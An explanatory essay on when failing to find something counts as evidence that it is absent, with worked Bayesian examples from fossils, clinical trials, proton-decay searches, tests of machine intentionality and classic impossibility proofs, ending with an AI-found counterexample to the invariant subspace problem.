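People who point out that nobody has found intentionality in a computer often mean it as a reason to think that computers lack it. Whether it is one depends on how likely the search was to succeed. For this purpose, we can describe a test with two numbers. The detection probability, d, is the chance of a positive result if the property is present, and the false-positive rate, f, is the chance of a positive result if it is absent.

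Suppose Marta looks for a key in a drawer in good light. If the key is there, she sees it 95 times in 100, so d = 0.95. If it isn't, she mistakes something else for it 5 times in 100, so f = 0.05. If she checks 2,000 drawers, half of which contain a key, she misses the key in 50 of the 1,000 drawers that have one and correctly reports no key in 950 of the 1,000 that don't. Of her 1,000 negative reports, 50 are wrong, so seeing nothing lowers the probability of a key from 0.5 to 0.05.

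The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't. A result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if the property is present, divided by how probable it is if the property is absent. For a positive result, this ratio is d/f. A negative result has whatever probability is left over, 1 − d in one case and 1 − f in the other, so:

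odds after a negative result = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

In Marta's case the ratio is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, which turns odds of 1 to 1 into odds of 1 to 19. Her brother peers through a crack in the drawer. He sees the key 10 per cent of the time when it is there, and almost never mistakes anything else for it. A fortune-teller says "yes" 30 per cent of the time, whatever the drawer contains.

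| Who checks | d | f | Ratio if positive | Probability after a positive | Ratio if negative | Probability after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta, in good light | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| Her brother, through the crack | 0.10 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| The fortune-teller | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

The brother's "yes" is better evidence than Marta's, but his "no" hardly changes the probability that the key is there. A test can therefore be excellent at confirming that something is present and nearly useless for showing that it is absent. The starting probability matters too. If Marta had been 99 per cent sure that the key was in the drawer, she would still be about 84 per cent sure after failing to see it.

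Weak negative results can add up. If ten people peered through ten different cracks and all saw nothing, the probability that the key is there would fall from 0.5 to about 0.26. But this assumes that whether one person misses the key is independent of whether the others do. If the key lies under an envelope, all ten will miss it for the same reason, and the later reports will add almost nothing to the first.

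### Fossils and the slogan

In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. If you are more likely to find something when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, then you are more likely to find nothing when the hypothesis is false. So if finding something would support the hypothesis, not finding it must count against the hypothesis. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a commentary on Sober's paper, calls this the "risk principle", because nobody can run a test that might support a hypothesis without risking a result that counts against it. Sober thinks the slogan survives because finding nothing often counts only very slightly against a hypothesis, and people treat that tiny difference as none.

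In his example, biologists want to know whether two living species have a common ancestor, so they send an expedition to look for fossils of an intermediate form. Let q be the chance that the expedition finds such a fossil if the form once existed. For simplicity, suppose that the form certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, and that otherwise there is one chance in ten that it did. Then d = q and f = q/10. A find has a likelihood ratio of 10 whatever q is, because q cancels. If the expedition finds nothing, the ratio is (1 − q)/(1 − q/10), which depends on q. If q is 0.9, the ratio is 0.11, which is strong evidence against common ancestry. If q is 0.01, which is more realistic given how rarely animals become fossils and how rarely anybody digs in the right place, the ratio is 0.99.

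Strevens uses this asymmetry to read the slogan differently. Biologists can agree on how strongly a fossil would support the hypothesis without agreeing on q. To judge how strongly an unsuccessful expedition counts against it, they have to estimate q, which depends on how the animals lived, what became of their bodies, and where the fossils ended up. Biologists will disagree about all of this, so they can agree that the failure counts against the hypothesis, but not on whether it counts heavily or hardly at all. On this reading, the slogan means that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence, the kind whose weight scientists can agree on.

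Strevens says he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it, and he calls one of its consequences "rather extreme". If nobody agrees on q, no amount of fruitless searching will count as scientific evidence unless the searchers have looked everywhere. But scientists don't need to agree on an exact value. If they agree only that q is at least 0.5, they can agree that the ratio in the fossil example is at most 0.53. A failed search is objective evidence to the extent that people with different views can agree on its minimum chance of success.

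### Evidence that nobody expected to find

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the slogan to an 1895 dispute about how certain foreign boulders reached England. Henry Howorth had suggested that Danish pirates brought them as anchors. If a glacier had carried them, he asked, where was the ridge of debris that it should have left at its front edge? Thomas Sheppard replied that somebody may already have found one, and that in any case, as the geologist Dugald Bell had remarked, absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists thought that the sea had once covered the land and that drifting ice had dropped the boulders. Bell answered that so much sea would have left traces in "innumerable localities", and hardly anyone had found any. His two positions are consistent, because the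 traces of a sea that covered the country would be much harder to miss than one ridge.

Bell's practice fits what Brewer calls the Probabilistic View, that missing evidence is strong evidence of absence only where people had good reason to expect to find something. Brewer objected in 2024 that this view leaves out a good deal of science. His example is the question of when plate tectonics began. Many geologists think blueschist, a type of rock, forms only where one plate slides beneath another, and they treat two other kinds of rock as similar signs. Apart from a few older specimens of one kind, all known examples of the three date from roughly the last billion years. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began no earlier. But the older a rock is, the more time it has had to be destroyed, so nobody should count on finding evidence from so long ago.

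Brewer instead proposes a Pragmatic View, which holds that geologists should treat the gap as evidence of absence because doing so gives them something to investigate. Those who think the plates moved earlier then have to explain the gap. They have suggested that erosion removed the blueschist, that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster, or that conditions were once wrong for blueschist to form, and they can test each suggestion.

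This is a good reason to study the gap, but not to believe Stern's conclusion. Stern seems to see that he needs more. He argues that the frequencies of the three kinds of rock rise and fall together over time, which they would not do if erosion had destroyed most of the rocks, because erosion affects each kind differently. This is an argument that early specimens would have survived, in other words that d is high, as the Probabilistic View requires. A researcher could likewise assume that a language model has no beliefs in order to see how much of its behaviour she can explain without them. The assumption may lead to good experiments, but it doesn't make it more probable that the model has no beliefs.

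### Trials that were too small

In medicine, researchers can often calculate d before they start. A positive result in a clinical trial is a statistically significant difference between two treatments. Researchers conventionally set the threshold for significance so that f, the chance of such a result when the treatments do not differ, is about 5 per cent. The chance of a significant result when the treatments do differ, d, depends on the size of the difference and the number of patients.

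Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, complained that doctors called trials "negative" when the trials had been too small to detect a difference. They cited a review of 71 trials without significant results, of which only 30 per cent were large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting even a 50 per cent difference between treatments. Their worst example was a trial comparing the drug octreotide with injections as treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. If the difference they were looking for was real, they had a 5 per cent chance of detecting it.

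So d was about 5 per cent and f, by convention, was also about 5 per cent, as in the fortune-teller's row of the table. The significance test therefore gave the researchers no information about whether that difference existed. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

Mistakes like this can do harm. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase. Only five found a significant effect. Researchers who combined all the trials found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 per cent. Doctors had been slow to recognize this benefit because so many trials had seemed to be failures. Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all. If there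 is, the useful question is how large an effect is still consistent with the data.

### The rule of three

When a search has found no cases whatsoever, a short calculation answers that question. Suppose a drug has a probability p of causing a certain side effect in any one patient, and doctors give it to n patients. If the patients are independent of one another, the chance that none has the side effect is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, this chance is very small, so a run without side effects makes large values of p implausible. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no cases has fallen to 5 per cent:

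1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 patients without a side effect, doctors can reasonably exclude a rate above 1 in 100, but not a rate of 1 in 1,000. With 10 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 per cent, slightly above the exact figure of 26 per cent. The bound shrinks as the number of patients grows but never reaches zero.

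The rule assumes that the doctors would notice every case. If they notice only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes about 3/(nd), so it is ten times as high if they miss nine cases in ten. The rule also assumes that future patients resemble the ones in the sample, so doctors can infer little about infants from three hundred healthy adults.

### Protons that did not decay

In the 1970s physicists proposed grand unified theories, which treat three of the fundamental forces as forms of a single force. These theories imply that protons, which seem stable, occasionally decay. Nobody can watch one proton for 10³⁰ years, but a large tank of water contains so many protons that a few should decay every year.

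The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan is such a tank. It holds 50,000 tonnes of pure water about a kilometre underground, and more than 11,000 light sensors watch for the flashes that decay products would cause. In *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0*, Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020) searched 22 years of data for decays into a positron and a neutral pion, the most likely kind under many of these theories, and found none.

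The limit follows from nearly the same arithmetic as the rule of three. A thousand tonnes of water contain about 3.3 × 10³² protons, so the exposure of 450 kiloton-years covered about 1.5 × 10³⁵ proton-years. The detection probability was about 37 per cent overall (40 per cent in the main part of the tank and 26 per cent in an outer layer), which reduces the effective exposure to about 5.6 × 10³⁴ proton-years. Physicists usually quote 90 per cent limits, for which the 3 in the rule becomes 2.3. Dividing by 2.3 gives a limit of 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. Takenaka and colleagues published the same figure, using a fuller calculation that allows for uncertainties.

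The consequences depend on the theory.

| Theory | Predicted lifetime for this decay | Decays the search should have recognized | Chance of recognizing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SU(5), an early unified theory | 10³⁰ to 10³¹ years | 5,600 or more | Practically certain |
| Unified theories with supersymmetry | About 10³⁶ years | 0.06 | About 5 per cent |

The SU(5) figures come from *Proton decay* (2023), and the supersymmetric estimate from *Deep Underground Science and Engineering Laboratory* (2011). Supersymmetry adds a partner for every known particle, which raises the energy at which the forces unify. The proton's lifetime grows with the fourth power of that energy, so ten times the energy means ten thousand times the lifetime. The failure to observe proton decay therefore refutes the original theory but has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 for the supersymmetric one.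 In March 2026, *50 Years of SUSY and SUGRA, circa 1974-2024, and Future Prospects* (2026) still cited the 2020 limit and drew this conclusion from it.

The collaboration also knows its false-positive rate. Atmospheric neutrinos sometimes produce flashes that look like a decay, and Takenaka and colleagues expected 0.59 such events. Even if protons never decay, there was a 45 per cent chance of at least one candidate, so a single one would have meant little. In a parallel search for decays into a muon, they found one candidate, expected 0.94 from neutrinos, and did not claim a discovery. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (Abe, Abe and colleagues, 2026) also found one candidate for each decay, in line with the background. The latest search, *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026), looked for a positron accompanied by an invisible particle, found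 no significant sign of this decay, and set a limit of 1.72 × 10³³ years.

The word "refutes" needs a qualification, because a theory yields a value of d only with further assumptions. *Minimal SU(5) theory on the edge* (2024) argues that the minimal theory can unify the forces and keep protons stable enough if physicists allow extra terms in its equations, and calls the contrary claim "simply wrong". Supersymmetric theories also imply a proton decay that produces a kaon. *Proton Decay in SUSY GUTs* (2022) recounts that calculations in 1999 seemed to exclude the minimal supersymmetric version, until theorists revived it by assuming that the partner particles were heavier.

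Physicists have also misjudged d. When an earlier detector found no decays in 1983, many lost confidence in grand unification altogether because they were sure that it should have found some. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (Dawid and Wells, 2024) argues that this certainty was unjustified, because the theorists had understated the uncertainty in their predictions and some unified theories without supersymmetry fit even today's limits. The supersymmetric theories later kept their supporters through repeated null results because they allow lifetimes far longer than any detector can reach. For the same reason, finding nothing neither refutes these theories nor supports them.

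### What would a test for intentionality detect?

Nobody knows d or f for any test of original intentionality in machines. To measure d directly, a researcher would need machines that everyone agrees have such intentionality, and there are none. To measure f, she would need machines that everyone agrees lack it. Most people would agree that kettles do, but a test's error rate on kettles doesn't indicate its error rate on language models.

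The natural substitute is to calibrate a test on people. A teacher can measure how well twenty questions about a story distinguish pupils who understood it from pupils who didn't. Both d and f are measurable, and the test is a good one. But f is low for pupils because they can hardly get twenty answers right without understanding the story, and a machine may have other ways of getting them right.

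Pregnancy tests show that calibration on one population may not hold for another. They detect a hormone and are very accurate among women. Men with certain tumours produce the same hormone and can test positive, so a false-positive rate measured on women is wrong for men. A pregnant dog tests negative because dogs do not produce the hormone, so d is wrong for dogs. The test works correctly in both cases, but it relies on a connection between pregnancy and the hormone that holds in women and not in men or dogs.

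Tests of intentionality could go wrong in both ways. An animal that has beliefs but no language will fail every test that consists of questions, so d for such a test is zero for anything without language. A language model receives tokens instead of letters, so it may miscount the letters in a word for a reason unrelated to whether its states are about anything. Critics who cite such mistakes as evidence that a model understands nothing need to argue that a model that did understand would probably not have made them.

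We can also use theory to find d when there are no known cases to calibrate on. Nobody has ever seen a proton decay, yet physicists know how often Super-Kamiokande would detect one decaying. They worked out from theory what particles would come out, simulated the light those particles would give off in the tank, and checked the sensors against particles that they can produce. Philosophers could do something similar if they agreed on a theory of intentionality, but for now each theory of content comes with its own d and f. For example, a follower of Dretske will give experiments that alter a model's internal states a low false-positive rate, and Keshet will give them a high one.

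Some negative results are still useful evidence despite the disagreement. Strevens's difficulty about fossils is less serious when people with different views can agree on a minimum, as they sometimes can here. A kettle has no states that track particular things and guide what it does, nobody predicts it better by treating it as a believer, and it has nothing resembling the causal powers of a brain. On nearly every theory in the dispute, a kettle with beliefs would differ from ordinary kettles in at least one of these respects, so the negative findings are strong evidence whichever of these theories is right. The same strategy does not work for a language model, because the results are positive on some of the theories and negative on others.

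### Turing on the machines people have seen

Many people are confident that machines cannot think, even though they have no particular test in mind. Alan Turing suggested an explanation in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, where he discussed claims that no machine could be kind, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. He observed that people seldom support these claims, and he suspected that the claims rest on induction. A person sees thousands of ugly machines, each with a very limited purpose and little variety in its behavior, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

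By the rule of three, someone who has examined 3,000 machines, and would have noticed beliefs in any of them, can be fairly confident that at most about 1 in 1,000 machines of that sort has beliefs. That is a useful result about typewriters, lathes and lifts. But the rule applies only if the next machine comes from the same population as the ones she has seen, and a new kind of computer does not. Turing thought that many of the limitations people had observed came from the very small storage capacity of the machines of his day. If he was right, the observations were evidence about machines with small memories, and they supported few conclusions about machines in general.

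His argument does not support the opposite conclusion. The English children are wrong to infer that nobody speaks French, but meeting only English speakers gives them no evidence that anyone does. Likewise, earlier machines were a poor sample, so whether a later one has intentionality remains open.

### Fluent text

The best-known evidence about language models is that they write fluently and to the point. We can treat this as a test of whether a model has states that are about things. If it does, it will very probably write well, so d is high, say 0.99. If it doesn't, training on human writing should still make it write well, provided the mimicry argument is right, so f is high too, say 0.98. The likelihood ratio of fluent text is then 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, which raises a probability of 0.5 to only 0.503.

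A failure would be more informative than this success. If a model wrote gibberish, the same numbers would give a ratio of 0.01/0.02, lowering the probability from 0.5 to 0.33. In the fossil case, by contrast, finding a fossil would be good evidence and failing to find one is weak evidence. But today's models seldom write gibberish, so we rarely get the more informative result.

This result depends on f, and the parties disagree about its value. The figure of 0.98 fits Searle's view of the Chinese room. Someone who thinks a model without any grasp of the world would write this well only half the time would set f at 0.5. The ratio is then about 2, and fluent text raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.66. For Dennett, a machine whose conversation people could reliably predict only by treating it as a believer would *be* a believer, so f is close to zero for rich enough behaviour. All three accept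 the same conversations as data, so observing more of them won't settle the disagreement about what a machine without intentionality would do.

The value of f also depends on how the machine came to talk. If a weather station's computer began to print apt remarks about the rain without ever having received any human writing, copying could not explain them, and f would be very low. A machine that could converse about anything in 1950 would have been much closer to this case than a chatbot is, because nobody could then train a machine on billions of sentences. The same words can therefore be strong evidence from one machine and almost no evidence from another. The strength of silence as evidence also varies between machines. If the station's computer never prints a remark, that is almost no evidence against intentionality, because the computer would probably stay silent even if some of its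 states were about the rain.

### How far negative results can go

If d is greater than f, each negative result multiplies the odds by a number below one. Enough negative results from good, independent tests can make a property's presence as improbable as anyone likes. The odds reach zero only if d is exactly 1, as when Marta empties the drawer onto the table. Even then, she has established only that the key isn't there. Suppose researchers used a perfect test for original intentionality on every computer ever built and got a negative result each time. They would know that no computer had ever had original intentionality, but not whether the next one could.

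The same holds for protons. If Super-Kamiokande ran for another thousand years without finding a single candidate decay, physicists would only raise the lower limit on the proton's lifetime. There is, however, a theoretical argument that protons cannot decay. *50 Years of SUSY and SUGRA, circa 1974-2024, and Future Prospects* explains that the Standard Model of particle physics has an exact symmetry that forbids the decay through the kinds of interaction from which physicists build the theory. This argument applies to real protons only if the Standard Model is complete, which the inventors of grand unified theories doubted.

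## What it takes to show that something is impossible

Marta's proof that the church key could not have been in her drawer needs one step of geometry. The longest straight line that fits in a box runs from one corner to the opposite corner. In a drawer of 15 by 10 by 5 centimetres, its length is √(15² + 10² + 5²), or about 18.7 centimetres, so a 25-centimetre key doesn't fit at any angle.

Her argument has the four parts of an impossibility result:

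- a defined class, here straight, rigid keys longer than 18.7 centimetres
- stated premises, which are the measurements and the geometry of boxes
- a derivation, which uses Pythagoras's theorem
- a conclusion that reaches no further than the class, namely that no such key fits in this drawer when it is shut

Marta doesn't have to try any positions, because the derivation covers all of them, including those she would never think of. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to find a fault in the measurements or the derivation, or show that the key is outside the class, for example because it has a hinge in the middle.

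### Squaring the circle

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine solutions to three old problems in geometry, or any proposed perpetual motion machine. The geometry problems require exact constructions using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Squaring the circle means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle. Doubling the cube means constructing the edge of a cube with twice the volume of a given one. Trisecting an angle means dividing it into three equal parts, by a method that works for every angle.

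The Academy explained that in more than seventy years, nobody who sent in a solution had understood how difficult these problems were. It also said that many people had given up useful work to square the circle because they believed a rumour that governments had promised large rewards. But the Academy had no proof that the constructions were impossible. Johann Lambert had shown in the 1760s that π is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. This doesn't prove that squaring the circle is impossible, because √2 is also irrational, and anybody can construct it as the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1.

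The refusal was sensible even without a proof of impossibility, because each new paper took a member's time and the earlier ones gave little reason to expect a correct solution. The Academy only needed to think success very improbable to have good reason to stop reading.

A similar record misled people about another construction. The Greeks could construct regular polygons with 3 and 5 sides, but for two thousand years nobody constructed one with a larger prime number of sides. In 1796 Carl Friedrich Gauss proved that a regular polygon with 17 sides can be constructed with ruler and compass. Fewer people had attempted this than had tried to square the circle, so the record was weaker evidence, but no such record could have shown which of the two constructions was possible.

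### Why no construction works

The French mathematician Pierre Wantzel settled the problems of the cube and the angle in 1837 by translating them into algebra. In modern terms, the argument for the cube goes as follows.

1. Start with two points one unit apart, and give every point coordinates.
2. The ruler draws straight lines and the compass draws circles. A new point appears only where two of these cross.
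3. The equation of a line contains x and y, and that of a circle also contains x² and y². To find where they cross, one needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots.
4. Every length that anyone can construct therefore comes from whole numbers by finitely many of these operations. Examples are √2 and √(1 + √2).
5. The degree of a number is the highest power in the simplest equation with whole-number coefficients that it solves. √2 solves x² = 2, so its degree is 2. √(1 + √2) solves x⁴ − 2x² − 1 = 0, so its degree is 4. Taking square roots can only produce numbers whose degree is a power of two: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
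6. A cube with edge 1 has volume 1, so a cube with twice the volume has an edge of ∛2. This number solves x³ = 2 and no simpler equation, so its degree is 3, which is not a power of two.

Trisection fails for the same reason. A 60° angle is easy to construct, but a third of it is 20°, and the cosine of 20° solves 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, which also has degree 3.

Proving that the circle can't be squared took another 45 years. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs sides of length √π, and anyone who could construct √π could also construct π. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π has no degree, because it solves no equation of this kind. He showed that if a number *a* other than zero solves such an equation, then e^a does not, where e is the base of natural logarithms. But e^(iπ) = −1, where i is the square root of −1, and −1 solves such an equation, x + 1 = 0. So iπ can't solve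 one, and therefore π can't either.

These proofs don't rely on anyone's failed attempts. They apply to every construction in the class, including those with a million steps that nobody will ever try, but only to that class. Archimedes trisected angles with a ruler that had two marks on it. A right angle is easy to trisect even with an unmarked ruler and compass, because 30° is constructible. Anyone can also construct a length of 355/113, which agrees with π to six decimal places. None of this contradicts Wantzel's and Lindemann's results, which concern exact constructions with an unmarked ruler and compass and, for trisection, a method that works for every angle.

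### Perpetual motion

In 1775 the Academy called perpetual motion absolutely impossible. It argued that, even without friction, a force can produce only an effect equal to its cause. This was a good principle, but nobody yet had a general way to measure the cause and the effect.

One popular design for a perpetual motion machine was a wheel with weights on hinged arms. The arms swing outwards on the descending side, so the weights there hang farther from the axle and seem to pull harder than those on the other side. Every wheel of this kind that people built came to a stop, but someone could always argue that one with better hinges would keep turning.

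Physicists could answer this once they had established the conservation of energy in the 1840s. In James Joule's best-known experiment, falling weights turned paddles in a tank of water. He found that about 772 foot-pounds of work always warmed a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. Other conversions, such as from electricity to heat, also had fixed rates. After a full turn of the wheel, every weight is back at the height where it started, so the falling weights have released exactly as much energy as it took to raise them. No energy is left over to drive a mill or even to overcome friction, however the inventor hinges the arms.

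Conservation of energy doesn't exclude every such machine. A ship that took heat from the sea, used all of it to turn the propeller, and left a trail of ice behind would keep the total energy the same. The second law of thermodynamics, which Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson formulated around 1850, excludes this ship. It implies that no engine can run indefinitely by turning heat from a single source at one temperature entirely into work. The engine also needs something colder, to which it gives up part of the heat.

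The class here is machines that do work without an outside supply of energy or without a difference in temperature. In the 1760s the London jeweller James Cox made a clock that nobody had to wind. It ran on changes in air pressure, which are an outside supply of energy, so it was not a perpetual motion machine, although Cox advertised it as one.

The impossibility of perpetual motion is as well established as the first and second laws of thermodynamics, and the failed machines are part of the evidence for those laws. Sadi Carnot in 1824 and Hermann von Helmholtz in 1847 both started from the impossibility of perpetual motion in their reasoning about heat and energy. Using the laws to rule out perpetual motion is not circular, because they also correctly predict how efficient steam engines can be, how much heat a chemical reaction gives off, and much else. Someone who rejects the laws to defend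 a perpetual motion machine has to explain those results in another way.

Even so, a measurement could in principle overturn the laws, but not the fact that the degree of ∛2 isn't a power of two. Physicists have already qualified the second law, because heat sometimes flows from cold to hot for an instant among a handful of molecules. The law rules out the ship only because this is extremely unlikely to happen on a large scale.

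### Von Neumann's proof

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that quantum mechanics rules out hidden variables, and many physicists accepted his argument as an impossibility proof. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how often each result of a measurement will occur, and two particles prepared in the same way may give different results. The particles may differ in some respect that the theory leaves out, and physicists call such missing facts hidden variables.

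Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, identify four premises, given here in simplified form.

1. Every physical quantity has an average in any large collection of particles.
2. The average of a sum of quantities is the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure those quantities together.
3. Each quantity corresponds to exactly one operator, the mathematical object that represents it in quantum mechanics. The operator for a function of a quantity, such as its square, is the same function of the operator.
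4. The operator for a sum of quantities is the sum of their operators.

Von Neumann used these premises to derive a formula for averages in any collection of particles. It implies that in every collection, the results for at least some quantities vary from particle to particle. If hidden variables fixed all the results, someone who knew the variables could sort the particles into groups in which no result varied, but the formula implies that no such groups exist.

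The trouble is in premise 2. In a sorted group, every particle gives the same result, so the average is that result. The rule about averages therefore becomes a rule about the values of single particles.

Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, uses an example about spin, a property that makes a particle behave like a tiny magnet. In suitable units, measuring spin along either the x or the y direction gives +1 or −1. Nobody can make both measurements on one particle at once. Quantum mechanics also has an operator for the sum of the two quantities, which physicists measure in a separate experiment, with the apparatus turned to the direction halfway between x and y. The result is always +√2 or −√2. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, so no particle can have values for all three quantities that obey premise 2.

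The averages satisfy it. Suppose 1,000 particles are in a state for which a measurement along x always gives +1. Quantum mechanics predicts that a measurement along y gives +1 half the time, and that the halfway measurement gives +√2 about 854 times in 1,000. Hidden variables could produce these figures in the following way.

| Particles | Value along x | Value along y | Value of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
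| 500 | +1 | +1 | +√2 |
| 354 | +1 | −1 | +√2 |
| 146 | +1 | −1 | −√2 |
| Average of all 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last value in each row differs from the sum of the two before it, but the averages add up as quantum mechanics requires (1 + 0 = 1). A theory of hidden variables has to reproduce the averages, because these are what physicists observe. The values for each particle don't have to add up in the same way.

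### Hermann, Bohm and Bell

The mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann published this objection in 1935. She pointed out that von Neumann's rule holds for collections that a quantum state describes, but that nobody had shown it for smaller groups selected by some new feature. She wrote that "the proof runs in a circle", because applying the rule to those groups assumes that no feature affects the results beyond what the quantum state already describes, which is what von Neumann wanted to prove.

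Hermann also considered the reply, on von Neumann's behalf, that new features of this kind would not fit the mathematics of quantum mechanics. She answered that the success of this mathematics so far doesn't show that undiscovered laws must have the same structure. According to *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014), physicists totally ignored her, and *Grete Hermann* (2008) adds that they went on citing von Neumann's proof.

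In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory in which every particle always has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. If the positions have a certain statistical distribution, the theory gives the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Bub uses Bohm's example of a particle in a box to explain how the theory avoids von Neumann's conclusion. Before anyone measures its momentum, the particle is at rest. The measurement changes the wave, which sets the particle moving, and the result is one of two opposite values with equal probability. So the experiment doesn't reveal a momentum that the particle already had, and the values the particle does have needn't be related in the way von Neumann assumed.

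The physicist John Bell later recalled that "in 1952 I saw the impossible done". Bohm's theory showed that something must be wrong with the proof, or with what people took it to prove, but it didn't show where the mistake was. Bell found the mistake in 1966, without knowing of Hermann's work. He built a small model in which a particle has definite values for its spin in every direction. He also proved a better theorem, which requires values to add up only for quantities that can be measured together. Even with this weaker premise, the theorem excludes hidden variables in all but the simplest systems. But it also assumes that a result doesn't depend on what else the physicist measures at the same time. Bell went on to question that assumption, since in Bohm's theory a result can depend on the other measurements.

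Physicists still disagree about how bad von Neumann's mistake was. Bell called the proof "foolish" in a magazine interview. Bub replies that premise 2 is a definition, so it can't be false. Von Neumann needed to say what the sum of two quantities is when nobody can measure them together, and he defined it as the quantity whose average is always the sum of their averages. On this reading, the proof correctly excludes theories in which particles have definite values for the quantities that quantum mechanics represents with operators, and those quantities are related to each other in the same way as the operators.

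Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, adds that von Neumann never claimed to exclude every kind of hidden variable. Von Neumann wrote that it "would be an exaggeration" to say that causality was finished, since quantum mechanics itself might be false. But he also wrote that there was currently "no reason and no excuse" for talking about causality in nature.

Mermin and Schack answer that premise 4 defines the sum as whatever quantity the summed operator represents. Premise 2 makes a further claim about that quantity, and this claim may be false for the sorted groups. Von Neumann thought that anyone who wanted hidden variables would have to give up premise 3 or 4, and with them the structure of quantum mechanics. He overlooked that they could instead give up premise 2 for the sorted groups and keep everything that experiments had confirmed. The argument continues in *Hidden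 Variables* (2024), which tries to rehabilitate von Neumann's analysis.

The dispute is partly over whether "the sum" of the two spins means the value along x plus the value along y, or the quantity that the halfway measurement measures, which is not the total of those two values. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't rule out Bohm's theory under either definition, so it never excluded hidden variables in general. Dieks may be right that von Neumann knew this, but then the physicists who cited the proof against every hidden-variable theory were wrong about which theories it covered.

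### An example nobody had found

A problem about Hilbert space, the setting of von Neumann's work on quantum mechanics, stayed open for decades. When a globe turns, nearly every line through its centre moves, but the axis stays where it is. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation, because the rotation takes every point on the axis to a point on the axis. In a space with finitely many dimensions whose coordinates can be complex numbers, every linear transformation, or operator, has at least one invariant line. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. "Bounded" means that the operator stretches nothing by more than a fixed factor. "Closed" means that if a sequence of points in the subspace has a limit, the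 subspace contains that limit.

Mathematicians had proved that the answer was yes for many kinds of operator. Victor Lomonosov's 1973 theorem covered every operator that commutes with a compact one, apart from trivial cases. (A compact operator behaves somewhat like one on a finite-dimensional space, and two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result.) In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators for which the answer was no, but these act on Banach spaces, a wider class than Hilbert spaces, where length is defined but angle need not be. Yadav (2005) still described the problem for Hilbert space as easy to state and open.

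Some mathematicians thought they could prove that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced such a proof in January 2013 and withdrew it after somebody found a gap within days. Enflo posted another in 2023. *On the solution of Kim, Pearcy and Shields problem and its consequences* (2026) still reported in July 2026 that nobody knew of any operator on a Hilbert space without an invariant subspace.

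In October 2026 OpenAI came close with a published construction of an operator that has no nontrivial closed *hyperinvariant* subspace. A subspace is hyperinvariant if every operator that commutes with the given one maps it into itself. This condition is stricter than ordinary invariance, so an operator can lack nontrivial hyperinvariant subspaces and still have nontrivial invariant ones. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the result left the ordinary problem untouched.

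On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its AI model Claude, that settles the question. The paper constructs a bounded operator on ℓ², the standard example of a Hilbert space, whose only closed invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space. An internal Claude model had found the proof on November 14, after reading part of OpenAI's construction. The model built the operator as the limit of a series of operators based on larger and larger finite blocks, using small disturbances to couple copies of the same block.

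The counterexample also required an impossibility proof, though only for a single operator. Someone who examines an operator and finds no invariant subspace may have missed one. Claude's paper instead assumes that the operator has such a subspace and derives a contradiction, which rules out every such subspace.

The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it. Such programs confirm that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. The auditors therefore also checked the definitions and confirmed that they describe a Hilbert space and not merely a Banach space.

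They then removed the word "closed" from the statement, and the proof no longer went through, as it should not, because the statement is false without that word. For any point other than zero, the finite combinations of that point and the results of applying the operator to it repeatedly form an invariant subspace. This subspace is never the whole of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, though it may not be closed. Removing a single word from the definition of the class can therefore turn a theorem into a false statement.

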